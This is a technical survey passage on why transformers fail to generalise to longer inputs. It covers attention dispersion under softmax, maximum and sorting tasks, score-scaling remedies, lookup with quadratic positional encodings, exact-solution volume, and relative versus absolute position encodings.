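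Even for easy functions, the guarantee is useful in practice mainly when one of its terms is measured instead of proved. For a sum of ten two-bit parities over 20 bits, the guarantee with one measured term becomes informative at 8,192 training examples. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, although there are only about a million different 20-bit strings.

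## Maximum and sorting: attention that spreads out on longer inputs

Majority and parity depend on every bit of the input. Finding the largest item in a list also requires comparing all the items, but the answer sits at a single position. One attention head can find it by giving larger items higher scores and copying the value of the highest-scoring item. In the saturated limit, where that item gets all the weight, this solution is exact at every length. With ordinary softmax, every other item keeps a little weight, and these small weights can add up on a long list.

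### Why bounded scores spread attention out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that any head whose scores stay within fixed limits eventually loses its focus. Let the $n$ scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and call $\delta = M - m$ the *score spread*. The softmax may also divide every score by a *temperature* $\theta$, where a lower temperature gives sharper attention. Then every weight $\alpha_k$ satisfies

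$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

Hahn's parity result relies on the same upper bound. Both bounds follow because the numerator of $\alpha_k$ lies between $e^{m/\theta}$ and $e^{M/\theta}$, and the denominator, a sum of $n$ such exponentials, lies between $n e^{m/\theta}$ and $n e^{M/\theta}$. Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ do not depend on $n$, every weight is of order $1/n$, which is called *dispersion*.

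The lemma assumes bounded scores, and a further theorem shows that transformers with a finite vocabulary have them. A finite vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, which fit inside a closed, bounded region. A feed-forward block is continuous, so it maps one such region to another. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its values, which stays inside their convex hull however many values there are. After a fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore still lie in bounded regions that do not depend on $n$, and so do the scores. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, every weight in every head that attends to the whole input falls below $\varepsilon$ once $n > e^{\delta/\theta}/\varepsilon$. The theorem does not cover networks with positional encodings that grow without limit, scores multiplied by something that grows with $n$, or layer normalisation with its stabilising constant set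 to zero, which is not continuous.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two of Google's open language models, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over all heads was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. With a spread of 5.69 and $\theta = 1$, the top item gets the most weight when all the others sit at the bottom of the range. Its weight is then

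$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-5.69}}$$

The table compares this best case with a list whose scores are evenly spaced over the same range.

| List length | Top weight, all others at the bottom | Top weight, scores evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 297 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

The spread varied widely between individual heads, from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B. In the best case, a head with a spread of 14.78 could keep half its attention weight on one token among 2.6 million, so the theorem does not rule out language models with some heads that stay sharp at any realistic length.

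Dispersion doesn't always cause errors. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that returns the first bit of a string correctly at every length, even though its attention to that bit fades as the string grows. The values at all other positions are exactly zero, so the output shrinks but keeps its sign. This doesn't work for finding a maximum, because any item could be the largest in another list and so needs a nonzero value.

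Veličković and colleagues used this to prove that a single head computing with limited precision fails on long enough lists. If a list has one large item and $n - 1$ copies of a smaller one, and the large item's weight drops below the rounding error, the head's output is identical to its output on a list of only small items. The network must then get one of the two lists wrong. With a spread of 5.69, failure is certain by about 38,000 items in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, and by about 2.5 billion in 32-bit arithmetic. Errors can start at much shorter lengths.

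### Training sharpens attention only for the lengths it sees

For softmax to imitate saturated attention, the top score's lead has to grow like $\ln n$, as in the hand-built networks described earlier. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact condition. To keep 95% of the weight at $\theta = 1$, a single top item needs a lead of 5.7 among 16 items, 9.9 among a thousand and 16.8 among a million.

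Finite parameters can supply a lead of 16.8, but training on lists of 16 items gives the network little reason to reach it. At a lead of 5.7 the loss is already low, and the gradient through the softmax is small, as with any nearly saturated head. Veličković and colleagues also proved that the spread is at most

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i \|x_i\|$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, $y$ is the vector that produces the query and $x_i$ are those that produce the keys. A larger spread therefore needs larger matrices (or larger input vectors), which weight decay resists. Norm growth moves a head towards the saturated limit, but wherever it stops, there is a length beyond which the head is no longer close to saturated.

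Chiang and Cholak saw this happen on the first-bit task. They analysed a one-layer network in which the first position has a score of $c$, all others have a score of 0, and each position contributes its own bit. This network is right on every string of length $n$ exactly when $c > \ln(n-1)$, because the first bit must outweigh all the others together. They suggested that training makes $c$ large enough for the longest training strings and no larger. When they trained transformers on strings of about 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested them on 1,000 bits, those trained on shorter strings put less attention on the first position. Those trained at length 10 were hardly better than guessing.

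To study the maximum, Veličković and colleagues used a network with a single attention head so that they could read its attention directly. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the network had to report the label of the item with the highest priority. Small feed-forward networks processed the items before the head and the head's output afterwards. They trained the network for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Guessing would score 10%. Attention was concentrated on the right item at the training sizes and spread out as the set grew. In a rougher test, attention in the first layer of Gemma 2B also became more diffuse when the prompt asked for the maximum of a longer sequence.

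Longer lists also bring the top scores closer together, which the lemma leaves out. With $n$ random priorities between 0 and 1, the top two differ by $1/(n+1)$ on average, which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. These close competitors probably cause more of the errors than the larger number of items does. In the best case of the table above, the top item among 4,000 has a weight of only 0.07, but the other weights are tiny and equal, so they average out over the ten labels. The right label then gets about 0.16 of the total weight and each of the others about 0.09, give or take 0.004, so a simple comparison would still find it. But if dozens of items near the top have almost the same score, their labels get almost the same weight as the right one, and no later step can determine which item was largest.

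### Adaptive temperature

The simplest repair is to lower the temperature when attention looks too diffuse. Setting it to zero in a trained network would give hard attention, but Veličković and colleagues argue against this, because on larger sets the wrong item often has the highest score and hard attention would then ignore the right one altogether. Their *adaptive temperature* depends on the entropy of the weights, $H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, which is 0 when one item has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all weights are equal. They collected inputs on which the largest item did not get the highest score, found the temperature that gave this item the most weight on each, and fitted a curve:

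$$\theta \approx \frac{1}{-1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4}$$

They never let the correction raise the temperature above 1. For entropies between about 2 and 5, the formula multiplies the scores by a little over 2. Applied to the trained maximum network without any retraining, it gave these accuracies, averaged over ten random starts:

| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
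|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains are statistically significant but small, at most 3.9 percentage points. We would expect small gains if many of the errors come from close competitors, since sharpening helps only when the right item already scores at or near the top.

The adaptive softmax did better in a larger model that could learn to use it. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms written out as text, using the adaptive softmax in every head during both training and testing. This model beat the ordinary one on nearly all thirty algorithms. Applying the formula only at test time did not work, because one number often spans several tokens, and a head should then not focus on just one of them. They describe the method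 as ad hoc, and their theorem still applies to it.

### Multiplying scores by log *n*

If the required lead grows like $\ln n$, the network can multiply its scores by $\ln n$, as Chiang and Cholak proposed for the first-bit task. With $c = 1$, the first position's exponential becomes $e^{\ln n} = n$, which is more than the $n - 1$ contributed by the others. Transformers with this change learned the task perfectly from every training length, including 10, and kept perfect accuracy on 1,000-bit strings. The effect in English-to-Vietnamese translation was smaller. When the models were trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested only on longer ones, the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. It did not change significantly when training and testing used the same mix of lengths.

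*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) applied the idea to language models, using the multiplier $s \ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. As inputs get longer, such a head puts all its weight on the top item if that item's score exceeds the runner-up's by more than $1/s$, and spreads its weight over all items if the full range of scores is below $1/s$. A head can therefore learn either behaviour and keep it at every length. A 162-million-parameter model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens retrieved a seven-digit number hidden in a text about ten times that long, while the same model with ordinary softmax failed beyond short contexts.

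That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Before testing, Nakanishi changed a constant in the models' rotary positional encoding (which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position) to 50 times its training value, without retraining. The ordinary model got worse even at short lengths, so part of its failure came from this change rather than dispersion. Using the new softmax only after training gave part of the benefit.

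### How fast the scores should grow

Other analyses give different rates. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies tokens that each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and $\rho$ to every other token, with all scores multiplied by $\gamma \ln n$. Each token's score for itself then exceeds its score for any other token by $\gamma(1-\rho)\ln n$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, attention is nearly uniform and all tokens move towards the same direction. If $\gamma$ is above it, every token attends only to itself and the layer does nothing. At the threshold, the gap between the scores is exactly $\ln n$, the same condition as in the first-bit task. But if the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, a multiplier of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is enough, because the highest of $n$ draws rises with $n$.

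Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, placed the keys at random on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and found a critical multiplier of order $n^{2/(d-1)}$. It grows with $n$ because more keys land near the query, and attention has to be narrower to separate them. With a multiplier of $\beta$, keys within a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ of the query share the attention, and the expected number of these is of order $n\,\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. Setting that number to 1 gives the critical multiplier. For an input a thousand times longer, the scores need to be only 1.24 times as large in 65 dimensions, but a thousand times as large in three.

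Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, put these results on a common footing by counting how many items lie close to the top. Let $N(t)$ be the number of items whose score is within $t$ of the highest, including the top item itself. The critical multiplier is of the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{t > 0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

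A multiplier far below $\Lambda$ gives the top two items almost the same weight, and one far above it gives nearly all the weight to the top item. For the scores (2, 1, 1), two competitors are 1 below the top score, so $\Lambda = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. For (2, 1.9, 1), the competitor 0.1 below the top score determines the value, so $\Lambda = \ln 2 / 0.1 \approx 6.9$. This is why a multiplier of 10 in the earlier saturation example gave the top item nearly all the weight for the first set of scores but only 0.73 for the second.

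In the maximum task, the closest competitor is typically about $1/n$ away in priority. For any smooth score function, $\Lambda$ therefore grows in proportion to $n$, as it does for random keys on a sphere in three dimensions, whose similarities to a query are also spread uniformly. A multiplier of $\ln n$ grows much too slowly to match this. It fixes a head only if the competitors do not get closer as their number grows.

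Measurements in language models also don't support a universal $\ln n$. Hayase and Karakida varied the exponent $\xi$ in a multiplier $(\ln n)^\xi$. Qwen-7B-Chat uses $\xi = 1$ by default, but exponents between 2 and 2.5 gave the best predictions beyond its 8,192-token training length. They also repeated Nakanishi's preliminary experiment on a 124-million-parameter model, which learned a separate multiplier for every length. An exponent of 0.4 or 0.5 fitted best. Nakanishi had fitted $a_1 \ln n + a_2$, while Hayase and Karakida left out the constant. A positive constant flattens the curve, which can look like the effect of a smaller exponent, so the two fits conflict less than they seem to.

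Using one multiplier for a whole model is a compromise, because different heads do different work. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn its own multiplier of the form $\delta + \beta(\ln n)^\gamma$ (with new meanings for these letters), and in a 120-million-parameter model a plain logarithm fitted many heads badly. They also replaced softmax with $\alpha$-entmax, a function that gives exactly zero weight to items whose scores fall below a threshold. If one item leads all the others by at least $1/(\alpha - 1)$, it gets all the weight at any length, so a lead of 2 is enough for $\alpha = 1.5$. In their comparison on the maximum task, combining the learned multipliers with $\alpha$-entmax extrapolated to longer lists better than either $\ln n$ scaling or adaptive temperature. Items that trail the leader by less than this required lead still share the weight, so crowding remains a problem.

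### Normalising after attention

The remedies so far all change the weights, but another approach leaves attention weak and enlarges the result. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a task where the head should attend to everything. The network reads tokens without repeats and must give equal probability to every token that has not yet appeared. A head with equal weights on all positions can solve this, because each token seen lowers its own output. But these weights divide each contribution by the length $s$. The paper proves that if such a network separates seen from unseen tokens by a margin $C$ at lengths 1 and 2, and satisfies one further balance condition, it separates them at every length, with a margin of at least $2C/s$.

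On long inputs, the head's output keeps the correct pattern but shrinks, so rescaling can restore it. The original transformer normalised after each block, but many later models normalise only the input to each block, which leaves the output shrunken. In experiments with nine tokens, networks that normalised after attention worked on longer inputs after training on three tokens or more. Networks that normalised both before and after the block worked reliably after training on two or more.

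They then trained 100 networks with different settings on the maximum task of Veličković and colleagues. Normalising after attention gave higher accuracy more reliably, and the advantage grew with the length of the list. This order also helped on nested brackets, but on only one of two other formal languages.

Normalisation can restore the strength of a faint but clean signal, such as a top item with a weight of 0.07 over an even background, but it can't separate two items with nearly equal weights because it enlarges both.

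### Two ways to sort a list

Crowding also determines which sorting networks work on longer lists. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to read 16 different whole numbers in random order, followed by a separator, and write them out from smallest to largest. At each step, the network must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. The networks had two layers with one head each and no positional encoding, although one layer is enough to express the task.

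All the networks that Gatmiry and colleagues analysed sorted lists of the training length almost perfectly. When they switched off the second attention layer, some networks kept their full accuracy (*single-stage*), others fell to about zero (*two-stage*), and almost none fell in between. Only the two-stage networks also sorted longer lists, up to the longest possible list, which contains every number in the vocabulary.

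**Single-stage.** The head in the first layer attends most strongly to the next larger number but also to several numbers above it. Its output blends these candidates, and the feed-forward blocks seem to pick out the right one, sometimes even when another candidate has more weight. At the training length, an average of 3.6 numbers have weights above 0.04. On lists eight times as long, the average is 8.7, and the blend is much harder to decode.

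**Two-stage.** The two layers divide the work according to the *gap* between the current number and the next one.

- At small gaps, the first layer usually finds the answer alone. In most of these networks, accuracy at a gap of 1 stays at 100% without the second attention layer.
- At large gaps, the second layer takes over. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced its head to attend to a number of their choice, the network wrote that number almost every time. Forcing the first layer's head in the same way, without changing what the second layer received, had almost no effect at gaps of 20 or more.
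- In between, the first layer appears to supply a hint. It attends to some number $x$ above the current number $z$, and the second layer then searches mainly between $z$ and $x$. At typical gaps, the second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

Because of the hint, the second layer has to rank only the numbers inside a narrow window, so its scores do not need to order the whole vocabulary correctly. The first layer also spreads its attention over fewer candidates than its single-stage counterpart, 3.1 instead of 8.7 on lists eight times the training length.

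The two solutions behave differently on lists with many small gaps. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 16 numbers cannot sort consecutive integers, even in a short list, while two-stage networks can. Random training lists rarely contain such runs. When 16 numbers are drawn from 256, about 6% of the gaps equal 1, but the chance that the four integers after a given number are also in the list is only about 8 in a million. In a list of 128 numbers, that chance is about 6%. A single-stage network can therefore have almost no training loss and still fail on the clusters of close numbers that are common in longer lists.

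Which solution a network learns depends on its random starting parameters, and Gatmiry and colleagues could control the result by changing their scale. With an initial scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks learned the two-stage solution. When the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, all 100 did, and when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead, none did. They suggest that the layer with larger initial parameters gets larger gradients and learns first. If the first layer solves the task early, little gradient remains to train the second. A harder task also favours the two-stage solution, which became more common with a larger vocabulary and less common with wider vectors, since these make close numbers easier to distinguish.

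Depth alone doesn't explain the difference. When each layer had two heads, every network of the standard width was single-stage and sorted longer lists. Even one-layer networks sorted longer lists once they had a second head. The failure therefore comes from overloading a single head, so the experiments provide little evidence about larger models, which have many heads in every layer.

### Finding the minimum reverses the pattern

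Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design to report only the smallest of 16 numbers, drawn with repeats from 1 to 4,096. Both solutions appeared again, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

Each solution has its own weak point. Two-stage networks fail when many numbers lie close to the minimum. Single-stage networks cope better with that but have trouble with repeated numbers. Suppose the minimum has a score of $a_1$ and each of $r$ copies of the next smallest number has a score of $a_2$. To put more weight on the minimum than on all the copies together, the head needs

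$$a_1 - a_2 > \ln r$$

This is the same condition as in the first-bit task, with $r$ equal competitors. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the extra layer helps two-stage networks reach this margin.

As lists get longer, crowding near the minimum increases much faster than repeats do. The two smallest numbers are roughly 240 apart on average in a list of 16 and only about 16 apart in a list of 256. Even in a list of 4,096 numbers, each value appears only once on average, so $r$ is usually 1 or 2 and the required margin is at most about 0.7. Repeats, the single-stage networks' weakness, therefore rarely matter at these lengths, while crowding, the two-stage networks' weakness, occurs in almost every long list.

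## Looking up a position: small parameter errors that grow with length

Finding a maximum requires a head to compare the items in a list, but two simpler tasks only require it to attend to the right place. In *first bit*, the network returns the first bit of a string. In *lookup*, it reads a string of $n$ bits followed by a number $k$ and returns bit number $k$, so for 1011001 and $k = 4$ the answer is 1. Dispersion makes trained transformers fail at first bit on long strings, and multiplying the scores by $\log n$ fixes this. Lookup has a further problem, which is that the highest score ends up at the wrong position, and sharper attention cannot fix that.

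### A score that peaks at the right position

For lookup, the head's scores must peak at position $k$, whichever $k$ the input names. One head can do this if the positional encoding gives each position $j$ the two numbers $j$ and $j^2$. With the query $(2k, -1)$, the score at position $j$ is

$$2kj - j^2 = k^2 - (j-k)^2$$

The $k^2$ term is the same at every position, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The nearest neighbours score 1 below the correct position, the next ones 4 below and the next 9 below. Because $e^{-1}$, $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-9}$ shrink so fast, the correct position keeps a weight of at least 0.56 at every length, and attention does not disperse. Yang and colleagues describe $j$ and $j^2$ as crucial for lookups of this kind.

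Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) proved in *Indexing* that one softmax layer of constant size is enough for lookup when $k$ comes after the string. When $k$ comes first and a marker at the end must give the answer, one small layer is not enough, but two are. In a single layer, neither the marker's query nor the keys of the bits depend on $k$, so the bits get the same relative weights for every $k$. In experiments with up to 64 bits, networks generally learned lookup where a small exact solution exists and struggled where none does. With polynomial encodings such as $(j, j^2)$, 158 of the 160 runs with a small solution available learned the task perfectly.

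The task is harder for a recurrent network when $k$ comes last, because the network has to store the whole string until it reads which bit to report. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) showed that the network's memory must grow in proportion to the length $N$. A one-layer transformer needs vectors with only about $\log N$ entries.

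### The share of parameters that solve a task

Transformers can therefore both express lookup and learn it at the training lengths. To study what happens on longer strings, Yijia Jessica Zhu and David Chiang measured how much of the parameter space exact solutions occupy. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, they restrict each of a network's $D$ parameters to the range from $-B$ to $B$ and define the *normalised exact-solution volume* as

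$$V(n) = \frac{\text{volume of the settings that are correct on every input of length } n}{(2B)^D}$$

This is the probability that parameters drawn uniformly from the allowed range solve the task exactly at length $n$. Their networks have one layer, one head, attention scores multiplied by $\log n$ and a feed-forward block of fixed width, but no layer normalisation. The positional encoding is $(j, j^2)$ for first bit and lookup, and there is none for majority and parity. The last column of the table shows how much each rate falls when $n$ rises from 51 to 511.

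| Task | Volume | Fall from 51 to 511 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | constant | none |
| Majority | $1/(n \log n)$ | about 16-fold |
| Lookup | $1/n^3$ | about 1,000-fold |
| Parity | 0 once $n > h + 1$ | already 0 for $h = 8$ |

Here $h$ is the number of hidden units in the feed-forward block, and the rates for majority and lookup leave out constant factors.

When the task is to return the first bit, if the attention scores fall off quadratically from position 1, they still do after any parameter change below a threshold that doesn't depend on $n$. The volume of solutions therefore stays above a positive constant as $n$ grows. It can't exceed one half, because swapping the network's two outputs turns every solution into a solution of the opposite task.

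**Majority.** The answer changes between $(n-1)/2$ and $(n+1)/2$ ones. The head outputs for these two counts differ by at most order $1/n$, so the output bias must fall in a window of about that width. The scores of ones and zeros must also agree to within about $1/\log n$, or the $\log n$ factor pushes the two outputs even closer together. Multiplying the two widths gives the rate, about $1/(n \log n)$.

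The parity of $n$ bits changes $n$ times as the number of ones goes from 0 to $n$, but each hidden unit can bend the output only once. With eight hidden units, no setting of the parameters works beyond nine bits.

The peak must be in the right place for $n$ different values of $k$, and errors that are harmless at small $k$ grow with $k$.

### How a tiny error moves the peak

In the trained network, the query for index $k$ is $ak + b$ and the key at position $j$ is $rj + sj^2 + c$, where $a$, $b$, $r$, $s$ and $c$ are vectors of two learned numbers. Subtracting the score at the correct position from the score $\Delta$ places to its right gives

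$$\Delta\,(2\chi k^2 + \ell k + \phi) + \Delta^2(\chi k + \delta)$$

with $\chi = a \cdot s$, $\ell = 2\,b \cdot s + a \cdot r$, $\phi = b \cdot r$ and $\delta = b \cdot s$. The correct position has the highest score if this gap is negative for every nonzero $\Delta$. In the ideal solution $\chi$, $\ell$ and $\phi$ are zero and $\delta$ is negative, so the gap is $\delta\Delta^2$.

Suppose that training gets everything right except that $\chi$ is 0.0001 instead of zero, with $\delta = -1$. The gap to the right-hand neighbour is then $2\chi k^2 + \chi k - 1$:

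- At $k = 10$ it is 0.02 + 0.001 − 1 = −0.979, so the correct position wins comfortably.
- At $k = 51$ it is −0.475, and the correct position still wins.
- At $k = 100$ it is 2 + 0.01 − 1 = 1.01, and the neighbour wins.

The attention peak is at the correct position up to $k = 70$ and too far to the right from $k = 71$. At $k = 200$ it is four places off. A network trained on strings of up to 51 bits would therefore attend most to the correct position on all its training data, so training would do little to reduce the error.

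Saturation does not help, because scaling up all the parameters multiplies every term of the gap by the same factor and leaves its sign unchanged. In the saturated limit, the head attends only to the wrong position. Multiplying the scores by $\log n$ has the same drawback. On a 200-bit string with $k = 100$, it lowers the correct position's weight from 0.20 to 0.005.

Since $k$ can be as large as $n$, $\chi$ must stay within about $1/n^2$ of zero and $\ell$ within about $1/n$, while $\phi$ and $\delta$ only need to stay within fixed ranges. The volume is therefore of order $1/n^3$. Zhu and Chiang proved that no other arrangement of the parameters gives a better rate. An exact solution has to keep the correct position's score within a constant of the highest, and comparing that position with its two neighbours at every $k$ gives both limits.

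### What training finds for lookup

To test whether these volumes predict length generalisation, Zhu and Chiang trained networks with eight hidden units from 20 random starts per task, on strings of 1 to 51 bits. They chose a saved copy of each network using only its accuracy at 51 bits. At 511 bits, the networks averaged 100% on first bit, 82.6% on majority and 59.6% on lookup, where guessing would score 50%.

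The lookup score is about what we would expect from a drifting peak. A head that is right up to $k = 70$ and then guesses, roughly like the one in the example, would score about 57%. Zhu and Chiang also computed $\chi$ and $\ell$ for 100 trained networks, 20 at each of five maximum training lengths $N$. Networks with smaller $N^2|\chi|$ (rank correlation −0.655) and smaller $N|\ell|$ (−0.516) were more accurate on longer strings.

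A modified version of the network prevents the term in $k^2$ from growing. The part of the query that depends on $k$ passes through $v/\sqrt{1 + \|v\|^2}$, whose length is always below 1, before it multiplies $j^2$. This change adds no parameters. It raises the volume from order $1/n^3$ to order $1/n$ because only one combination of parameters still has to shrink. Both versions started from the same parameters and were trained on the same batches.

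| Longest training string | Test length | Original | With the bounded term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 111 | 57.2% | 63.4% |
| 21 | 211 | 55.2% | 74.1% |
| 31 | 311 | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| 41 | 411 | 55.1% | 84.4% |
| 51 | 511 | 59.6% | 85.1% |

This is better evidence than the ranking of the tasks, because the two networks differ only in the term that, according to the analysis, causes the errors. But the remedy applies only to lookup, and the improved networks still get about one question in seven wrong at 511 bits.

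Volume does not always predict accuracy. Adding the sine and cosine of the position to the majority network lowers the volume to order $1/(n^3 \log n)$, mainly because the positional terms in the scores must cancel those in the values to within about $1/n$. The volume shrinks faster than it does for lookup, yet these networks scored 87.5% at 511 bits, better than the majority networks without an encoding. Zhu and Chiang report this as the only counterexample in their experiments.

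A likely reason is that volume includes only settings that are right on every input, while the experiments measure accuracy on random inputs. A slightly misplaced majority threshold affects only nearly balanced strings, whereas an error in $\chi$ makes the lookup head attend to the wrong position for every $k$ beyond some point. Volume also treats every setting in the allowed range as equally likely, but Zhu and Chiang acknowledge that the initial parameters and training can favour particular regions.

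### Two opposite verdicts on first bit

Kövér and colleagues prove that almost no parameters solve the task with a fixed margin on long inputs. This is consistent with the constant volume for first bit because the two results concern different networks. In Zhu and Chiang's model, a fixed region of parameters solves first bit with a fixed margin at every sufficiently large length.

One difference is how the scores are scaled. Kövér and colleagues use ordinary softmax, so if the scores are bounded, attention spreads out as the input gets longer. Zhu and Chiang's networks multiply the scores by $\log n$, so a fixed lead over the other scores is enough to keep attention concentrated at any length.

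The positional encoding also matters. The proof by Kövér and colleagues treats the size of the embeddings as a constant, but $j^2$ grows without limit. With a score of $-(j-1)^2$, the first position keeps a weight of at least 0.72 at every length, even without the $\log n$ factor. A growing multiplier does not rescue every encoding, though. Zhu and Chiang found that the volume for first bit is zero if the encoding is $(\sin j, \cos j)$, and networks trained with it scored 55% at ten times the training length. This encoding nearly repeats itself, since position 45 is seven full turns after position 1 to within 0.02 radians. On long strings, many later positions therefore score almost as high as the first. (Standard sinusoidal encodings use many frequencies, which makes such near-repeats much rarer.)

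Layer normalisation could in principle restore the diluted signal in Kövér and colleagues' network, but with random parameters it almost never amplifies the signal enough, even at $\varepsilon = 0$. Zhu and Chiang's networks do not use it, and it is not known how adding it would change their volumes. The exact first-bit network of Chiang and Cholak needs neither $\log n$ scaling nor layer normalisation, because its values at all other positions are exactly zero. They explain that training does not find this network because random embeddings fill every entry of the vectors and each layer adds its input to its output, which makes exact zeros unlikely.

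A parameter setting that works at all lengths must lie in the solution region for every $n$. If the volume of that region shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, the settings that are right at every length have zero volume. In Zhu and Chiang's model, the volume shrinks to zero for lookup, majority and parity, but not for first bit. The majority result makes Kövér and colleagues' conjecture of a positive volume for that task less plausible, but does not refute it, because the two architectures differ.

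### Relative and absolute positions

The encoding $(j, j^2)$ is defined at every position, but a learned absolute encoding stores one trained vector per position, so it is undefined beyond the training length, as *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out. Relative encodings make the score depend on the distance between two positions. Rotary encoding, for example, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so position affects their dot product only through the difference between the two angles.

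Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single attention head to copy the token $K$ places before the last one. The training strings had 8 to 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the test strings had up to 48. With $K = 1$ and eight random starts, the accuracy of the head with rotary encoding fell from 1.00 at 12 tokens to 0.83 at 48. The head with a learned absolute encoding had perfect accuracy at the training lengths but only about 0.07 on longer strings, where random guessing would give 0.05.

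In the rotary heads, the keys share a common direction whatever the token, and for $K \ge 2$ the queries share that direction rotated by $K$ steps. The average score at distance $d$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i \cos\big((d-K)\,\theta_i\big)$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the rotation speeds and the $p_i$ are weights that add up to 1. All the cosines reach their peak at $d = K$, so new, larger distances do not overtake it. In every run and at every length, the head attended most to the token $K$ places back. (For $K = 1$ the trained head works somewhat differently, and mainly has to avoid attending to itself.)

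The peak stays in place as the string grows, but its weight shrinks through dispersion. For $K = 3$, the measured weight roughly follows $1/(1 + 0.0096(L-1))$ for a string of $L$ tokens, which gives 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.69 at 48. If the formula held that far, the weight would be 0.09 at 1,000 tokens, so relative encoding alone does not guarantee success on very long inputs.

With a learned absolute encoding, the vectors for positions beyond 16 get no gradient because they never appear in a training example. The head keeps attending to some fixed position inside the training range. Interpolating or rescaling the vectors after training left accuracy at chance. Ruoss and colleagues had earlier restored length generalisation by drawing position numbers at random from a larger range during training, so that every vector gets trained.

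The contrast also appeared in a two-layer transformer with four heads that had to copy the token three places back at every position. At 48 tokens, the rotary version kept an accuracy of 1.00, while the absolute version fell to 0.37. Most of the absolute version's score came from the first 16 positions, where it remained accurate. Its accuracy at the other positions was at chance level.

Some relative encodings cannot select every distance. ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score steadily with its distance, scored about 0.97 for $K = 1$ but only 0.11 to 0.13 for $K = 2$, because its bias always favors the nearest token. A T5-style encoding, which learns a bias for each distance, could select any distance, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on longer strings because all distant positions share one bias.

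This explanation depends on softmax. Singh and colleagues also trained rotary heads that use the scores directly as weights (*linear attention*). These scored 0.96 at the training lengths and 0.07 at 48 tokens, while the softmax head scored 1.00. Training constrains the linear weights only at the 16 training distances, and many combinations of the 32 rotation speeds fit those distances but give large weights elsewhere. Softmax weights sum to one across all positions, so training favours a score that stands out clearly from the rest. But Sabbaghi and co-authors proved in 2024 that a linear transformer with relative positions generalises on a different task, so softmax is not always necessary. Singh and colleagues also do not explain why gradient descent produces the shared direction.

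### The advantage reverses when the target stays at a fixed place

The task in these experiments suits relative encodings, because the answer is always the same distance back. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, compared different kinds of tasks. They fitted only the positional part of a head's scores at length 20, applied the fitted scores to longer inputs, and measured the share of new positions from which the head still attended to the right place. Relative encodings can work on longer inputs when the target is a fixed distance away, such as the previous token. A learned absolute encoding that reuses its last trained vector for all later positions can work when the target is at a fixed position, such as the first token. Neither works when the distance grows with the input, as in copying the first half of a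 string into the second.

When the task was to look up the first token, the rotary head fitted at length 20 was right from 80% of the new positions at length 30, 20% at length 60 and 4% at length 512. A relative encoding can express this task, because a score that rises with distance always peaks at the first token, the furthest one back. Rotary encoding can produce such a score over a long range, but the fit did not select it.

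Han and colleagues also trained small transformers of three sizes with five encodings on seven tasks, taking 2,625 measurements in total. The share computed from the fitted scores perfectly separated the 6 combinations of encoding and task that generalised from the 29 that did not. The simple rule about fixed distances and fixed places separated them equally well. The theory covers only tasks in which the contents of the tokens do not reveal where to attend.

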